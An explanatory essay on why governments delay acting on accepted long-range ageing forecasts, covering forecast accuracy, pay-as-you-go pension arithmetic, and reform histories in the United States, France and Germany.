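# Why governments fail to act on long-range forecasts they accept as reliable

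## What does it mean to accept a forecast and not act on it?

The trustees of Social Security, the public pension programme of the United States, must report to Congress every year on its finances. The Treasury secretary, the acting labor secretary, the health secretary and the commissioner of Social Security signed the latest summary in June 2026. The "best estimates" in that summary, the Social Security and Medicare Boards of Trustees' *Status of the Social Security and Medicare Programs* (2026), are that the retirement fund will run out of reserves in the last quarter of 2032, after which income would cover 78% of the benefits that the law promises. The trustees urged lawmakers to act sooner rather than later, but Congress has passed no law to close the gap. According to the Social Security Board of Trustees' *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026), the only law of the past year that substantially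 affected the programme's finances, a tax act of July 2025, made them worse.

Governments fairly often publish a long-range forecast, plan their budgets around it, and leave the problem alone for years or decades. Population ageing offers the best cases to study, because the forecasts are official and some are old enough to check. The same question now arises with forecasts of when AI systems will match or pass human ability. "Accept" and "act" need careful definition, though, because a government may have accepted less of a forecast than it seems to have, or done more about it.

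### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

A forecast is a statement of what someone expects to happen, with or without a probability. A projection is a calculation of what follows if certain assumptions hold. For example, to project how many women will be in their early twenties five years from now, demographers multiply the number now in their late teens by an assumed chance of surviving the five years. They do this for each age group and both sexes, add births and migrants at assumed rates, then repeat the process for the next five years. Strictly, they can make a projection without claiming that its assumptions will come true. *A Guide to Global Population Projections* (O'Neill, Balk and colleagues, 2001) explains that demographers who distinguish the two words use "forecast" only for the projection they think most likely, but that many people use them interchangeably.

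A scenario commits its author to even less, because it describes a possible future without giving it a probability. Climate scientists use scenarios to work out how much warming different emissions paths would cause. The *Annex I Glossary* of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, defines them as "neither predictions nor forecasts". A government that publishes a scenario and then does nothing has not contradicted itself, because it never said what it expected to happen.

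The Social Security Board of Trustees forecasts births, deaths, immigration and wages as best it can, but holds the law fixed in its projections. The trustees have therefore accepted a conditional statement, that the retirement fund will be empty by the end of 2032 unless Congress changes the law. They do not expect Congress to leave the law unchanged for ever, and think it "very likely" that lawmakers will need to raise the programme's income, cut its costs, or both. They also make projections under more optimistic and more pessimistic assumptions, and consider outcomes as good or as bad as those unlikely. The retirement fund still runs out, in 2035 under the optimistic assumptions and in 2031 under the pessimistic ones.

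Budget offices similarly publish a "baseline" that shows how spending and revenue would develop if existing laws and policies continued. The White House's Office of Management and Budget says in its *Current Services Estimates* that its baseline does not predict how the budget will turn out, but considers it useful to "warn of future problems if policy is not changed". The Congressional Budget Office, the nonpartisan agency that prepares budget estimates for Congress, does not try to predict how Congress might change the law.

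Official Social Security projections are calculations, and they do not amount to an official expectation that Congress will do nothing. The trustees calculate what the programme could pay from its own income, which implies a 22% benefit cut in late 2032. The White House baseline instead calculates the cost of paying all promised benefits, so it shows no cut, and spending rises from $2,248 billion in 2032 to $2,353 billion in 2033. The congressional baseline also shows no cut because, as Congressional Budget Office deputy director Mark Hadley explained after a House hearing, the agency is legally required to assume that scheduled benefits are paid in full even after the trust funds are exhausted. These projections would contradict each other if they were predictions, but they are compatible as calculations of different things.

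### Degrees of acceptance

An accepted forecast is one that a government publishes as its own, builds into its budget, or says it believes. Any of these is enough, but some are better evidence than others of what the people in charge think.

Publishing a forecast is the weakest sign that a government accepts it, because an official can sign a report routinely. The Social Security Board of Trustees, for example, is legally required to report every year, and its 2026 report was its 86th.

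Basing a budget on a forecast goes further, because other decisions then depend on it. In its February 2026 outlook, the Congressional Budget Office (2026) projects that federal spending will rise from 23.3% of GDP in 2026 to 24.4% in 2036, partly because of Social Security and Medicare, the health programme for older people. The office also accounts for ageing in its economic forecast, through slow growth in the supply of workers. But the law sets many of the rules for baseline projections, so a forecast can enter the budget without any politician having thought about it.

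A statement of belief is stronger evidence, and the trustees' signatures come close to one. All four signers sit on the board because of the government posts they hold. The law also provides for two trustees from outside, to represent the public, but those seats have been vacant since July 2015. So the government cannot put the forecast down to some independent expert whom it never agreed with. (What the four privately think is another matter, and no document will settle it.)

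This gap therefore differs from the more familiar failure in which nobody in power believed the warning. A finance minister who thinks the forecasters are wrong can be expected to leave the law alone, and the remedy is better evidence or forecasters with a better record. But if the minister has signed the forecast, more evidence of the same kind probably won't change much. To explain the inaction, one then has to look at whether waiting was reasonable, at voters and organised interests, and at what happens to a forecast inside government.

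In practice, it is hard to distinguish a government that disbelieves a forecast from one that accepts it and fails to act. A government can accept the direction of a forecast but doubt the size or timing of the change. The finance ministry may believe the forecast while the legislators who would have to vote on a remedy have never looked at it. If the only sign of acceptance is that an agency published some figures, disbelief remains a plausible explanation for the inaction.

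### Degrees of action and the action lag

"Doing nothing" is rarely literal either. The easiest response for a politician is to talk about the forecast. Axios' *Social Security trust fund to fall short in 2032* (2026) reports that, in the week of the 2026 report, House Speaker Mike Johnson told a local radio station he had a plan to fix "entitlement" spending, meaning programmes such as Social Security that pay benefits as of right. Appointing a commission goes further, because somebody then has to write down options and estimate their cost, though nobody has to adopt any.

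When a government legislates, it has to decide who pays and when. The political scientist Alan Jacobs, who studies why some elected governments accept costs now for the sake of the future, distinguishes two things a pension reform can do. It can make a policy investment, which imposes costs now to prevent larger losses later, or a delayed redistribution, which costs nothing now and moves a future loss from one group to another.

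The American reforms of 1977 and 1983 were investments. *The Politics of When* (Jacobs 2008) describes the 1977 act as the country's largest single peacetime tax increase up to then. It took more than 0.4% of GDP a year from contributors in its first four years to build up surpluses for later. The 1983 act imposed tax rises and benefit cuts of over half a percent of GDP in the years through 1989.

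Margaret Thatcher's 1986 pension reform in Britain was mostly a delayed redistribution. It cut the state's earnings-related pension, but the cuts took full effect only in 2010. By 2033 they would roughly halve spending on that pension and take 4 percentage points off the payroll contributions that fund it. Most of the gain to workers in 2033 would therefore come from pensioners that year, while people in 1986 gave up little. The reform also contained one small investment, an option to leave the state scheme for a private pension. The government expected this to cost about £1 billion over five years and to save contributors 0.1 percentage points of payroll tax about forty years later.

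Most accounts of welfare reform treat Britain as more radical than the United States because its benefit cuts went much deeper. Jacobs reverses the ranking by asking who bore costs early. Both rankings are defensible, and a delayed redistribution is a form of action. It may even be a humane one if it gives people decades of notice in which to save. But it imposes very little on anyone who can vote against it now, so a government's ability to manage it is weak evidence that it can manage an investment.

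Either sort of measure counts as completed action only once the law is in force. The action lag is the number of years between when a government accepts a forecast and when a law that deals with the forecast problem takes effect. If a finance ministry publishes its own forecast of a pension shortfall in 1990, and a law raising the retirement age takes effect in 2004, the lag is 14 years.

The lag is harder to measure in real cases. It is longer if counted from the first official publication of the forecast than from the first time a minister said he believed it. If a law phases in slowly, the measured lag ends long before the law takes full effect, as happened with the British cuts. The law also has to address the problem, and the American tax act of 2025 doesn't count because it worsened the pension fund's prospects. A new lag can also begin after a reform. When Congress passed the 1983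 reform, official projections had the system solvent until 2060, so the lag on today's shortfall began only later, when the trustees accepted that a new shortfall was coming.

If a government has not yet passed a law, the lag is still growing, so any figure for it is a minimum. In comparisons between countries, an average that includes only governments that eventually acted will make governments in general look quicker than they are.

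### How ageing turns into a pension bill

In a pay-as-you-go pension scheme, today's workers pay for today's retirees. Nobody's contributions sit in an account with their name on it; the money comes in from wages and goes out again as pensions. If the scheme is to balance in a given year, the contributions of all workers must equal the pensions of all retirees:

contribution rate × average wage × number of workers = average pension × number of retirees

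Dividing both sides by the total wage bill gives the rate that workers have to pay:

**contribution rate = (average pension ÷ average wage) × (retirees ÷ workers)**

The first term measures how generous the scheme is. The second is the dependency ratio, the number of retirees for each worker, which rises as the population ages. The trustees describe the cost of Social Security in essentially the same way.

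Suppose a scheme's average pension is 40% of the average wage. The 40% is illustrative, but the worker numbers come from US Social Security, which had about 2.6 workers for each beneficiary in 2025. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Highlights from the 2026 Social Security Trustees Report* (2026) gives 2.3 for 2034, when most of the baby boomers will have retired, and 1.9 for 2075.

| Year | Workers per retiree | Retirees per worker | Contribution rate needed |
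|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2.6 | 0.38 | 15.4% of pay |
| 2034 | 2.3 | 0.43 | 17.4% of pay |
| 2075 | 1.9 | 0.53 | 21.1% of pay |

The pension is no more generous in the last row than in the first, yet each worker pays over a third more for it. The American ratios count disabled workers and survivors as well as retirees, so they only loosely fit a pure retirement scheme. Even so, the result is close to the official figures. The trustees put the programme's actual cost at 15.37% of taxable pay in 2026, rising to 20.45% in 2085.

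The United States does not collect that much. The payroll tax is 12.4%, and other income adds only a little. In 2025 the programme cost $160 billion more than it took in, and the trust funds' reserves covered the difference. While reserves last, the equation does not force a government to change either the tax or the pension. The depletion date is when the trustees project that the reserves will run out and the programme can pay only what comes in.

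After that, the government has to raise the contribution rate, bring in money from other taxes, try to change the ratio of workers to retirees (by raising the retirement age, say, or admitting more workers from abroad), or let pensions fall relative to wages. If it refuses to do any of the first three, pensions have to fall. In the illustrative scheme, a contribution rate held at 15.4% with 1.9 workers per retiree pays for a pension of about 29% of the average wage, down from 40%.

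## How reliable were the population forecasts that governments had?

A government can decide how generous its pensions are, but it has to forecast how many retirees there will be for each worker. Ministers would have a fair excuse for ignoring those forecasts if they had usually been poor. The United Nations has published population forecasts since the 1950s, and they have been fairly accurate for people of working age. Where they were wrong about rich countries, they mostly underestimated ageing. Forecasts of how much money a pension fund would hold were much less accurate, for reasons that have little to do with population forecasting.

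### Counting people who are already alive

Demographers make most national forecasts with the cohort-component method. They move each cohort, a group of people born in the same few years, forward a few years at a time and allow for deaths, migration and births. *How Accurate Are the United Nations World Population Projections?* (Keilman, 1998) describes the United Nations version, in which forecasters apply assumed birth rates in each five-year round and add the surviving babies to the youngest group. A mistaken birth rate therefore takes about 20 years to affect the number of workers and about 65 to affect the number of pensioners.

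Suppose a country has a million people in their late twenties, and its forecasters assume that 85% will live another forty years. Ignoring migration, they forecast 850,000 people in their late sixties. If 88% survive instead, there will be 880,000, and the forecast will be 3.4% too low, which is a small error for a forty-year forecast. The error grows at higher ages, where more of the cohort has died and the survival rate matters more. If the forecasters assume that half of today's forty-year-olds will reach 80, and 57% do, their forecast for that group will be 12% too low.

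The number of future workers is less certain than the number of future pensioners. If people work from age 20 to 64, the workforce spans 45 single-year age groups. Forty years from now, the oldest 25 of these groups will consist of people alive today, and the other 20 of people not yet born. Forecasters who overestimate births by 10% throughout would therefore overestimate the workforce by about 4%, if the age groups are of similar size, but their forecast of pensioners would not change.

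In October 1983, Ballantyne, the chief actuary of US Social Security, wrote in *Actuarial Status of the Old-Age and Survivors Insurance and Disability Insurance* that most of the people who would draw benefits over the next 75 years were already alive. The number of workers, however, depended on future birth rates, which vary more. He put the ratio at 3.2 workers per beneficiary and expected it to fall to about 2 by the middle of the 21st century. Social Security's trustees now expect 1.9 in 2075.

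### How large the errors were

*Beyond Six Billion* (2000), a report by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, is the fullest test of the old forecasts. It compares past United Nations and World Bank projections with the United Nations' later estimates of what had happened.

In 1958 the United Nations forecast a world population of 6.28 billion in 2000. Its 1998 estimate for 2000 was 6.06 billion, so the forecast was 3.6% too high. The 1968 forecast was 7% too high, although it covered ten fewer years, and it was the only one in the series with an error above 4%. The errors were generally small partly because populations turn over slowly. According to World Bank projections, about half of the people alive in 1998 would still be alive in 2050.

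World totals make population forecasts look more accurate than they are for single countries, because overestimates for some countries cancel underestimates for others and migration doesn't change the total. Governments need national figures, and for single countries the average error, whether too high or too low, was just under 5% five years ahead and 17% thirty years ahead.

Forecasts for large countries were more reliable for planning than the average error of 17% suggests, because that average gives every country equal weight and the worst forecasts were for small countries and those with poor statistics. Twenty years ahead, the average error was 19% for countries with under a million people and 4% for those with more than 100 million. Errors were also smaller in industrial regions than in developing ones at every horizon.

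Some of the error came from starting with the wrong population. Keilman notes that Nigeria's 1991 census found 88 million people, when demographers had expected 123 million. No method could have produced a good forecast from the higher figure. Across countries, the starting figure was off by about 3% on average.

The professional forecasts were also clearly more accurate than two crude methods that the National Research Council tested. Assuming that each country's population would never change gave an average error of 41% after thirty years, and assuming that it would keep growing at its most recent five-year rate gave 23%. The professionals' average error was 17%, even though the council gave the crude methods later, corrected starting figures that the professionals had not had.

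Pensions, however, depend on the age structure, and the errors varied widely by age. Projections of the number of people between about 15 and 64 were never off by more than 2% for any major world region. The errors were larger for the youngest and oldest groups. In projections for Europe and Northern America made 15 years ahead, the United Nations expected 12% too many children under five and 12% too few people aged 80 or over.

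### Which way the errors ran

The forecasters expected birth and death rates to fall more slowly than they did, and both mistakes make a population look younger than it will be. Their fertility forecasts for industrial countries were 4.5% too high on average after twenty years. Keilman examined a dozen United Nations forecasts from the 1950s to the 1980s and looked at the world death rate in ten of them. The forecast rate was too high in all ten, in every five-year period he could check.

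More recent official forecasters have made the same mistake about births. In Japan and South Korea they repeatedly projected that fertility would level off or recover, but it kept falling. The US Social Security trustees assumed a long-run rate of 2.0 children per woman in 1983 and still assumed 1.9 in 2025. They cut the figure to 1.75 in 2026, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *Analysis of the 2026 Social Security Trustees' Report* (2026). A shortfall in births begins to affect pensions about twenty years later, when fewer people than expected start work.

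Forecasters did not always understate ageing. The United Nations expected too many people over 65 in the Soviet Union, where life expectancy stagnated between 1970 and 1985 and fell for men. In China, the forecast for people over 80 was up to 10% too high after only ten years, partly because the starting figures were wrong, and the forecasters also expected too few children. The United States was the only country for which they expected too few people at both ends of the age range. They did understate ageing in most of the rich countries with large public pension schemes, and by a wide margin for the very old.

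If a minister trusts a forecast that understates ageing and passes a reform that later proves too small, the forecast is a reasonable defence. It is a poor defence for passing no reform at all when even the mild forecast showed a problem.

### What the forecasters missed

Sceptics of long-range population forecasting can point out that demographers before the Second World War did not expect the baby boom, and that in the mid-1960s they did not expect it to end so abruptly. Forecasts for Europe and Northern America overestimated the number of children, which Keilman attributes to the second failure. He reviewed earlier studies of industrial countries, where forecasts of the number of under-fives were up to 30% too high after 15 years. He concluded that the forecasts had been useful for perhaps 10 to 15 years ahead, "but certainly not longer".

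Forecasters also struggled with migration, and the National Research Council found that they got even its direction right in only 60% of cases. More sophisticated methods have not made forecasts much more accurate. Forecasts improved between the late 1950s and the late 1960s, but when the council compared forecasts covering the same number of years, it found only weak signs of later improvement.

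Keilman's limit of 10 to 15 years is fair for planning primary schools, since all the pupils 15 years from now are unborn, but it is too strict for pensions. Forecasters in 1940 missed the baby boom, but this did not affect a 1975 forecast of the number of pensioners in 2015, because by 1975 the boomers had been born and counted and the later drop in births was clear. The Social Security actuaries used this information. Goss (2023), who later became the programme's chief actuary, told a Senate committee in *Protecting Social Security for All* that the actuaries knew in 1983 that the baby boomers would start to retire in 2008 and that smaller generations would replace them at work. Congress therefore had 25 years' notice of the start of the change, from a forecast that did not depend on predicting births.

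The sceptics have a stronger case against longer-range forecasts. Nearly all the people who will be working in 75 years have not yet been born, so a forecast of how many workers will support each pensioner depends mostly on predicting fertility and migration. Even an accurate forecast at that range may be partly luck. In 1983 the trustees assumed net immigration of 400,000 people a year, and by 1997 they had raised that to 900,000. They had overestimated births and underestimated migration, and the two errors partly offset each other in the forecast of the workforce.

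### Why solvency until 2060 became 2034

After the 1983 reform, the trustees projected that Social Security's combined retirement and disability funds would still have reserves in 2060. They now expect those reserves to run out in 2034, and those of the retirement fund alone to run out in 2032. Forecasts of ageing were not to blame for this change, so it does not show that they are worthless.

To forecast a pension fund's finances, actuaries have to project wages, employment, inflation, interest rates and the number of people who become disabled, as well as the population. Huston (2023), in *Social Security*, a study for the Congressional Research Service, compared the trustees' projections since 1983 with the outcomes. Projections for fifteen years ahead were off by 4% on average for the number of workers per beneficiary, and by 40% for the size of the reserves relative to a year's spending.

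The reserves are much harder to forecast because they are the accumulated difference between two large sums, income and costs. For 2010, the 1983 projection put income at 12.8% of taxable payroll (the earnings on which people pay the tax) and costs at 10.3%, leaving a surplus of 2.5%. Actual costs that year were 13.5%, about 30% above the projection, which turned the surplus into a deficit. The fund also loses the interest it would have earned on the missing surpluses, so one bad decade lowers the reserves in later decades too.

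In 1983 the trustees projected that the fund's reserves in 2020 would equal 538% of a year's spending, but they equaled about 262%. The same report's forecast of workers per beneficiary in 2020 was off by only 0.3, or 11%. This is a single pair of results, and Huston had very few observations beyond twenty years, but the same contrast appears in shorter-range forecasts.

The Social Security Administration's *Disaggregation of Changes in the Long-Range Actuarial Balance* (Chu and Burkhalter, 2026) sorts every annual revision since 1983 by cause. The actuarial balance is roughly the programme's average income minus its average cost over the next 75 years, as a percentage of taxable payroll. It fell from +0.02 in the 1983 report to −4.42 in the 2026 report. The first column of figures below adds up the paper's yearly entries for the 1984 to 1994 reports, and the second gives the paper's totals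 for the whole period.

| Cause of the change in the balance | 1984–1994 reports | 1984–2026 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the 75-year window | −0.48 | −2.51 |
| Economic data and assumptions | −0.81 | −0.90 |
| Population data and assumptions | +0.71 | −0.51 |
| Disability data and assumptions | −0.65 | −0.31 |
| Laws and regulations | +0.10 | −0.26 |
| Methods and programme data | −0.99 | +0.05 |
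| Total (with rounding) | −2.15 | −4.44 |

More than half of the total decline comes from the moving window rather than from forecasting error. Each year the actuaries drop the past year from the 75-year average and add a new one at the far end. In 1983 the early years were in surplus and the distant ones in deficit, so the average was bound to get worse even if every projection came true. Koitz (1997) points out in *Social Security Financing Reform* that projections at five-year intervals would have made this obvious to Congress, but the trustees first published them three months after the bill became law.

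However, the moving window cannot explain the change in the depletion date. With the same income and costs, a fund runs out in the same year regardless of which 75 years are averaged.

Most of the fall in the date until which Social Security was projected to stay solvent happened early. Koitz lists the date in each report, and it had fallen to 2049 by 1985, 2036 by 1992 and 2029 by 1994, a loss of some thirty years in just over a decade. Over those same reports, revisions to the population figures improved the balance by 0.71 points, while economic assumptions, disability and changes in method worsened it. One of the largest changes in method, in 1985, concerned the ages of immigrants. Even if its 0.33 points are counted as a population error, the population revisions still improved the balance overall. When the balance fell by 0.66 points in 1994, the Social Security Board of Trustees attributed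 most of the fall to lower expected wage growth, more disability and a new sample of earnings records.

Goss gives a simpler explanation, in which the age distribution "has followed expectations" and two economic surprises hurt the programme's finances. The first was inequality. Workers pay the tax only on earnings up to a ceiling, which rises with the average wage. In the early 1980s about 90% of covered earnings fell below it. Between 1983 and 2000 the pay of the top 6% of earners rose much faster than the average, and the taxed share fell to 82.5%. That cost the programme about 8% of its expected payroll tax revenue. The second was the deep recession of 2007–09 and the weak recovery in productivity that followed. The Roosevelt Institute (2026), a think tank, blames the same two things, though it puts more of the fault on how the government handled the recession.

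The recession obviously had nothing to do with the date reaching 2029 in 1994. What it did was help to undo a partial recovery. Chu and Burkhalter's figures show the balance improving from −2.23 in 1997 to −1.70 in 2008, then sinking to −2.67 by 2012. (Goss also remembers the 1983 promise as a little more modest, with reserves lasting to the mid-2050s.)

In the first ten years after the reform, the economy grew faster than the trustees had projected, and by the end of 1992 the reserves were $331 billion instead of the $245 billion they had expected. The fund was therefore ahead of its forecast while the long-range outlook was worsening sharply. A legislator who looked only at the current balance would have seen no reason to worry.

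The trustees also published a pessimistic projection in 1983, in which the money ran out in 2027. Koitz calls its resemblance to later forecasts an accident, because it rested on different assumptions. Among other differences, it assumed 1.6 children per woman and much longer lives than the trustees expected in 1997.

Population revisions have lowered the balance by 0.51 points since 1983, and 0.44 of those points came in the 2026 report, mostly because it assumed lower fertility and immigration. The revision worsened the long-range outlook but barely changed the outlook for the next eight years, and the combined depletion date stayed at 2034. Lower fertility has little effect sooner because children born in the late 2020s would not pay much payroll tax before the late 2040s, long after the reserves run out.

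Goss notes that in all 33 reports up to 2023, the trustees put the depletion date between 2029 and 2041. The date is still uncertain, and the Social Security Trustees' *Operations of the Combined OASI and DI Trust Funds* (2026) gives 2048 under optimistic assumptions and 2032 under pessimistic ones. But even the optimistic date is earlier than the central projection made in 1983. That projection gives Congress a decent excuse for not acting in the later 1980s, when the official forecast still showed decades of solvency, but the excuse no longer held by the early 1990s.

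## How long did governments take to act on forecasts of ageing?

By the early 1990s the American, French and German governments had all published forecasts that ageing would make their pension schemes much more expensive. Each has passed at least one reform within about five years of accepting such a forecast, but has left some other part of the problem alone for much longer. All three have also recently weakened or suspended measures meant to deal with the problem. China's leaders, who do not have to win elections, forecast ageing in 1980 and took decades to respond.

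### The United States

In 1974 Social Security's trustees reported the programme's first large long-range deficit. Ageing caused part of it, and a badly designed formula caused much of the rest. In 1972 Congress had linked benefits to prices in a way that compensated future retirees for inflation twice, once through their rising wages and again through the benefit rates. Jacobs describes the 1977 act's changes to benefits as little more than a repair of this flaw. The burden came from higher taxes. From 1979 workers and employers paid a higher rate on a larger share of earnings, and the government projected that they would not have to pay more than this until 2029.

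The retirement fund was running short of money again within three years. Benefits rose with prices and revenue rose with wages, and between 1979 and 1981 prices rose faster than wages. The trustees warned in 1980 that the fund might be unable to pay on time by late 1981 or early 1982. Congress first gave it some of the disability fund's revenue, then let it borrow from the disability and Medicare funds until the end of 1982. The retirement fund borrowed $17.5 billion, enough to pay benefits through June 1983. President Reagan signed the 1983 act on 20 April, about ten weeks before the first payment the fund could not have covered.

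The act imposed some costs almost at once. Pensioners waited until January 1984 for a cost-of-living increase due in July 1983. That January, a payroll tax rise planned for 1985 also took effect, better-off pensioners began to pay income tax on up to half of their benefits, and new federal employees had to join the scheme. The rise in the full retirement age from 65 to 67 started much later, with people who turned 62 in 2000, and will be complete in 2027, when those born in 1960 reach 67.

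Congress therefore took about five years to act on the 1974 forecast and three to act on the 1980 warning. Both times the money was close to running out; in 1977 the trustees expected the disability fund to be empty by 1979. So the two acts are poor evidence that Congress responds to a shortfall thirty years away. They do show that Congress was willing to deal with distant costs when it also had to prevent an imminent shortfall.

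No such deadline has applied to the present shortfall, and every attempt to close it has failed. The 13 members of an advisory council appointed in 1994 split between three plans. In 1998 President Clinton asked Congress to set aside the budget surplus until it had fixed Social Security, but no reform followed. President Bush appointed a commission in 2001 and campaigned in 2005 to let workers put part of their payroll tax into personal accounts. Neither chamber of Congress voted on the idea, although his party controlled both.

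In 2010 the chairmen of a deficit commission, Alan Simpson and Erskine Bowles, proposed a later retirement age, lower benefits for high earners and a higher ceiling on taxed earnings. Eleven of the 18 members supported the plan, three short of the number needed to send it to Congress. President Obama later offered to slow the annual increases in benefits as part of a wider budget deal with Republicans. They never reached a deal, and he dropped the offer in 2014.

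Congress acted in 2015, when the disability fund was about a year from running out. It shifted some payroll tax revenue from the retirement fund to the disability fund, much as it had shifted revenue the other way in 1980. This let the disability fund keep paying benefits but barely improved the finances of the programme as a whole.

Two laws then made the retirement fund's prospects worse. In January 2025 President Biden signed the Social Security Fairness Act, which raised benefits for public employees who also have a pension from a job outside the programme. The Congressional Budget Office had told Congress that this would cost about $196 billion over ten years and empty the retirement fund roughly half a year sooner. The tax act of July 2025 made lower income tax rates and a larger standard deduction permanent, and gave people over 65 a further temporary deduction. The Social Security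 Board of Trustees explains that pensioners will therefore pay less income tax on their benefits, and that tax goes to the trust funds. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget estimates that the act worsened the 75-year outlook by 0.16% of taxable payroll, about a quarter of the year's deterioration.

As things stand, retirees face a 22% benefit cut when Social Security's retirement fund runs out in late 2032. If Congress let the retirement and disability funds share their reserves, the cut would come in 2034. Huston reports that income would then cover 83% of benefits, falling to 65% by 2100. The 75-year gap is 4.42% of taxable payroll, or about 1.5% of GDP. To close it immediately through the payroll tax alone, Congress would have to raise the 12.4% rate by 4.25 percentage points, and by more if it waited. The gap has not been this large since 1977, when Congress passed the first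 of its two reforms.

### France

In 1991 the French prime minister, Michel Rocard, publicly accepted a forecast of ageing in his preface to the *Livre blanc sur les retraites*, a White Paper on pensions that the state planning agency, the Commissariat général du Plan, had prepared with four ministries. France had had three contributors for each retiree in 1970. Rocard told readers to expect 1.9 in 2010 and, by 2040, 1.7 at best and 1.3 at worst. If the law did not change, the average contribution rate would rise from 18.9% of wages to 25% in 2010 and could reach 35% in 2040, an increase he called unacceptable.

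Rocard expected readers to object that forecasters had failed to predict the oil shocks, and he conceded that the economic assumptions beyond 2010 were shaky. But he wrote that 2010 "is tomorrow, and it is already settled". He praised Germany for dealing with the same problem so far in advance. His own next step was a public debate, after which the government and parliament would decide.

The National Assembly discussed the White Paper on 14 May 1991. One speaker opposed even a proposal to restrict extra pension rights for parents to those who had stopped work (Assemblée nationale, *3e séance du 14 mai 1991*, 1991). Rocard left office the next day. His two Socialist successors held more consultations but passed no reform.

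Édouard Balladur's conservative government took office in March 1993 and had a pension reform in place by the end of August. Private-sector workers would need 40 years of contributions for a full pension instead of 37.5, and their pensions would be based on their best 25 years of earnings instead of their best ten. The reform also gave a firm legal basis to raising pensions in line with prices rather than wages, which governments had done informally since 1987. The changes began in January 1994 and did not apply to public employees, and few people protested.

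In November 1995 Alain Juppé, the next prime minister, tried to apply the longer contribution period to civil servants and to the special schemes for groups such as railway workers. Strikes stopped much of the country's transport for about three weeks, and he withdrew the pension measures. Civil servants kept their 37.5 years until a 2003 law, which François Fillon, then social affairs minister, carried through despite large strikes. The Institut de l'entreprise (2007), a business think tank, praised that law for linking the contribution period to the average length of retirement, but thought the 1993 and 2003 reforms would not be enough. The government changed the special schemes in 2007 and 2008, after another transport strike.

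Meanwhile the demographic outlook remained poor, so later ministers had no reason to be less concerned. The Conseil d'orientation des retraites (2019), the official pensions council, describes a projection in which, from 2005, the number of people turning 60 each year rises from about 500,000 to more than 800,000. If labour force participation did not change, France would go from about two workers per retiree in 2000 to one in 2040. These figures count people in the labour force rather than contributors, so they don't show that Rocard's forecast was wrong.

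The legal pension age was harder to change. France had lowered it to 60 in 1982, and a 2010 law raised it to 62 in steps from July 2011, despite months of demonstrations. A 2014 law introduced by Marisol Touraine, the social affairs minister, lengthened the contribution period again, to reach 43 years by 2035. President Macron then tried to replace the country's 42 schemes with a single points system. Transport workers went on strike for weeks in the winter of 2019–20. The government suspended the bill when the pandemic began and never revived it.

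Emmanuel Macron's next attempt to reform French pensions, in 2023, was simpler. It raised the minimum retirement age to 64 by 2030 and brought forward the requirement to contribute for 43 years to receive a full pension. On 7 March, police counted 1.28 million demonstrators against the reform. The government used Article 49.3 of the constitution, which lets it pass a bill without a vote unless the National Assembly passes a no-confidence motion, and survived such a motion by nine votes. The law took effect that September.

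In October 2025 Sébastien Lecornu, who had no majority in the National Assembly, offered to suspend the increase in the retirement age in exchange for Socialist support. *Retraite à 64 ans* (Yehaiten, 2026) describes the suspension as part of a deal over the social security budget. It took effect on 1 September 2026 (MoneyVox, *Retraites*, 2026) and runs until early 2028, after the next presidential election (Lilley, *Who is affected by France's pension reform suspension*, 2026). People born in 1964, for example, can retire at 62 years and nine months instead of 63. The head of the main pension fund expects nearly 70,000 additional people to retire in 2026 as a result (RTL, *70.000 néo-retraités supplémentaires*, 2026).

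French politicians have since proposed both restricting pensions and making them more generous. RTL's *Les pensions de retraite gelées jusqu'à 2030* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the committee that monitors the pension system recommended no increases in pensions until 2030. The Senate voted in November to restore the 2023 reform, but Yehaiten considers this mainly symbolic, because the government opposes it and the National Assembly is likely to remove it. The Jerusalem Post's *France's Le Pen promises earlier retirement for many if she wins election* reports that Le Pen, a leading candidate for president, has promised to let many people retire earlier. Her party also wants to create a fund that would pay workers a lump sum when they retire.

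France has acted on its forecast. Attac and Fondation Copernic, who campaigned against the reforms, cite official figures in which the average pension fell from 79% of the wage in 1995 to 72% in 2007, with 65% projected for 2020. Rocard warned of a gap of nearly 300 billion francs in 2010, about €46 billion before adjusting for inflation. Pierre Moscovici, a former finance minister and former head of the national audit office, puts the present deficit at €6 billion, rising to between €30 billion and €40 billion in 2050. Rocard's and Moscovici's figures cover different years and probably use different definitions, and some of the improvement came from higher contributions and state subsidies. Even so, successive reforms have removed a large part of the problem, many of them by moving the cost from future workers to future pensioners.

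*En attendant le prochain coup de grisou contre les retraites* (2026), an essay from the left-wing economists' group Les Économistes atterrés, argues that politicians have repeated since the 1990s that people must work longer, and have ignored the other ways of paying for pensions. Accepting Rocard's forecast did not commit any government to a pension age of 64, because it could have raised contributions instead. But a funding gap remains, and by late 2026 no French government had secured lasting agreement on any way to close it.

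### Germany

On 9 November 1989, after about two years of discussion, West Germany's parliament passed the reform that Rocard admired. The main opposition party supported it. From 1992 pensions rose with net wages instead of gross wages, and later measures would make people work longer or accept a smaller pension. By 2010 contribution rates were to be about three percentage points lower than without the reform.

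Werding (2026), a member of the German government's council of economic advisers, notes that Germany's birth rate has been too low to replace the population for about fifty years, while life expectancy has kept rising. In 1997 Helmut Kohl's government passed a law that would have slowed pension increases as people lived longer. Gerhard Schröder campaigned against the law, won the 1998 election, and suspended it before it took effect.

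Schröder's government then did much the same thing more thoroughly. In 2001 it reduced future pension increases, subsidised private saving to fill the gap, and aimed to keep the contribution rate at or below 20% until 2020 and 22% until 2030. In 2004 it added a "sustainability factor", effective from 2005, which automatically slows pension increases when the number of pensioners per contributor rises, so politicians did not have to vote for each reduction. In 2007 the next government, a coalition of the two largest parties, decided to raise the pension age from 65 to 67 between 2012 and 2031.

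Politicians of both parties soon made exceptions. In 2008 they gave pensioners larger increases than the formula allowed, and in 2009 they promised that pensions would never fall in cash terms. From 2014 people with 45 years of contributions could retire at 63 without a deduction. In 2018 the government guaranteed that until 2025 a standard pension (one earned over 45 years at average pay) would not fall below 48% of the average wage. The sustainability factor cannot reduce pensions below that level while the guarantee applies.

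In December 2025, parliament extended the guarantee to 2031 and gave more pension credit to parents whose children were born before 1992. Börsch-Supan and Ruland (2026), an economist and a former head of the pension insurers' federation, write that the two measures add billions to the scheme's costs. They consider it imperative to bring back the sustainability factor. At almost the same time, the coalition behind these measures acknowledged the problem by appointing a commission to make the system sustainable after 2031.

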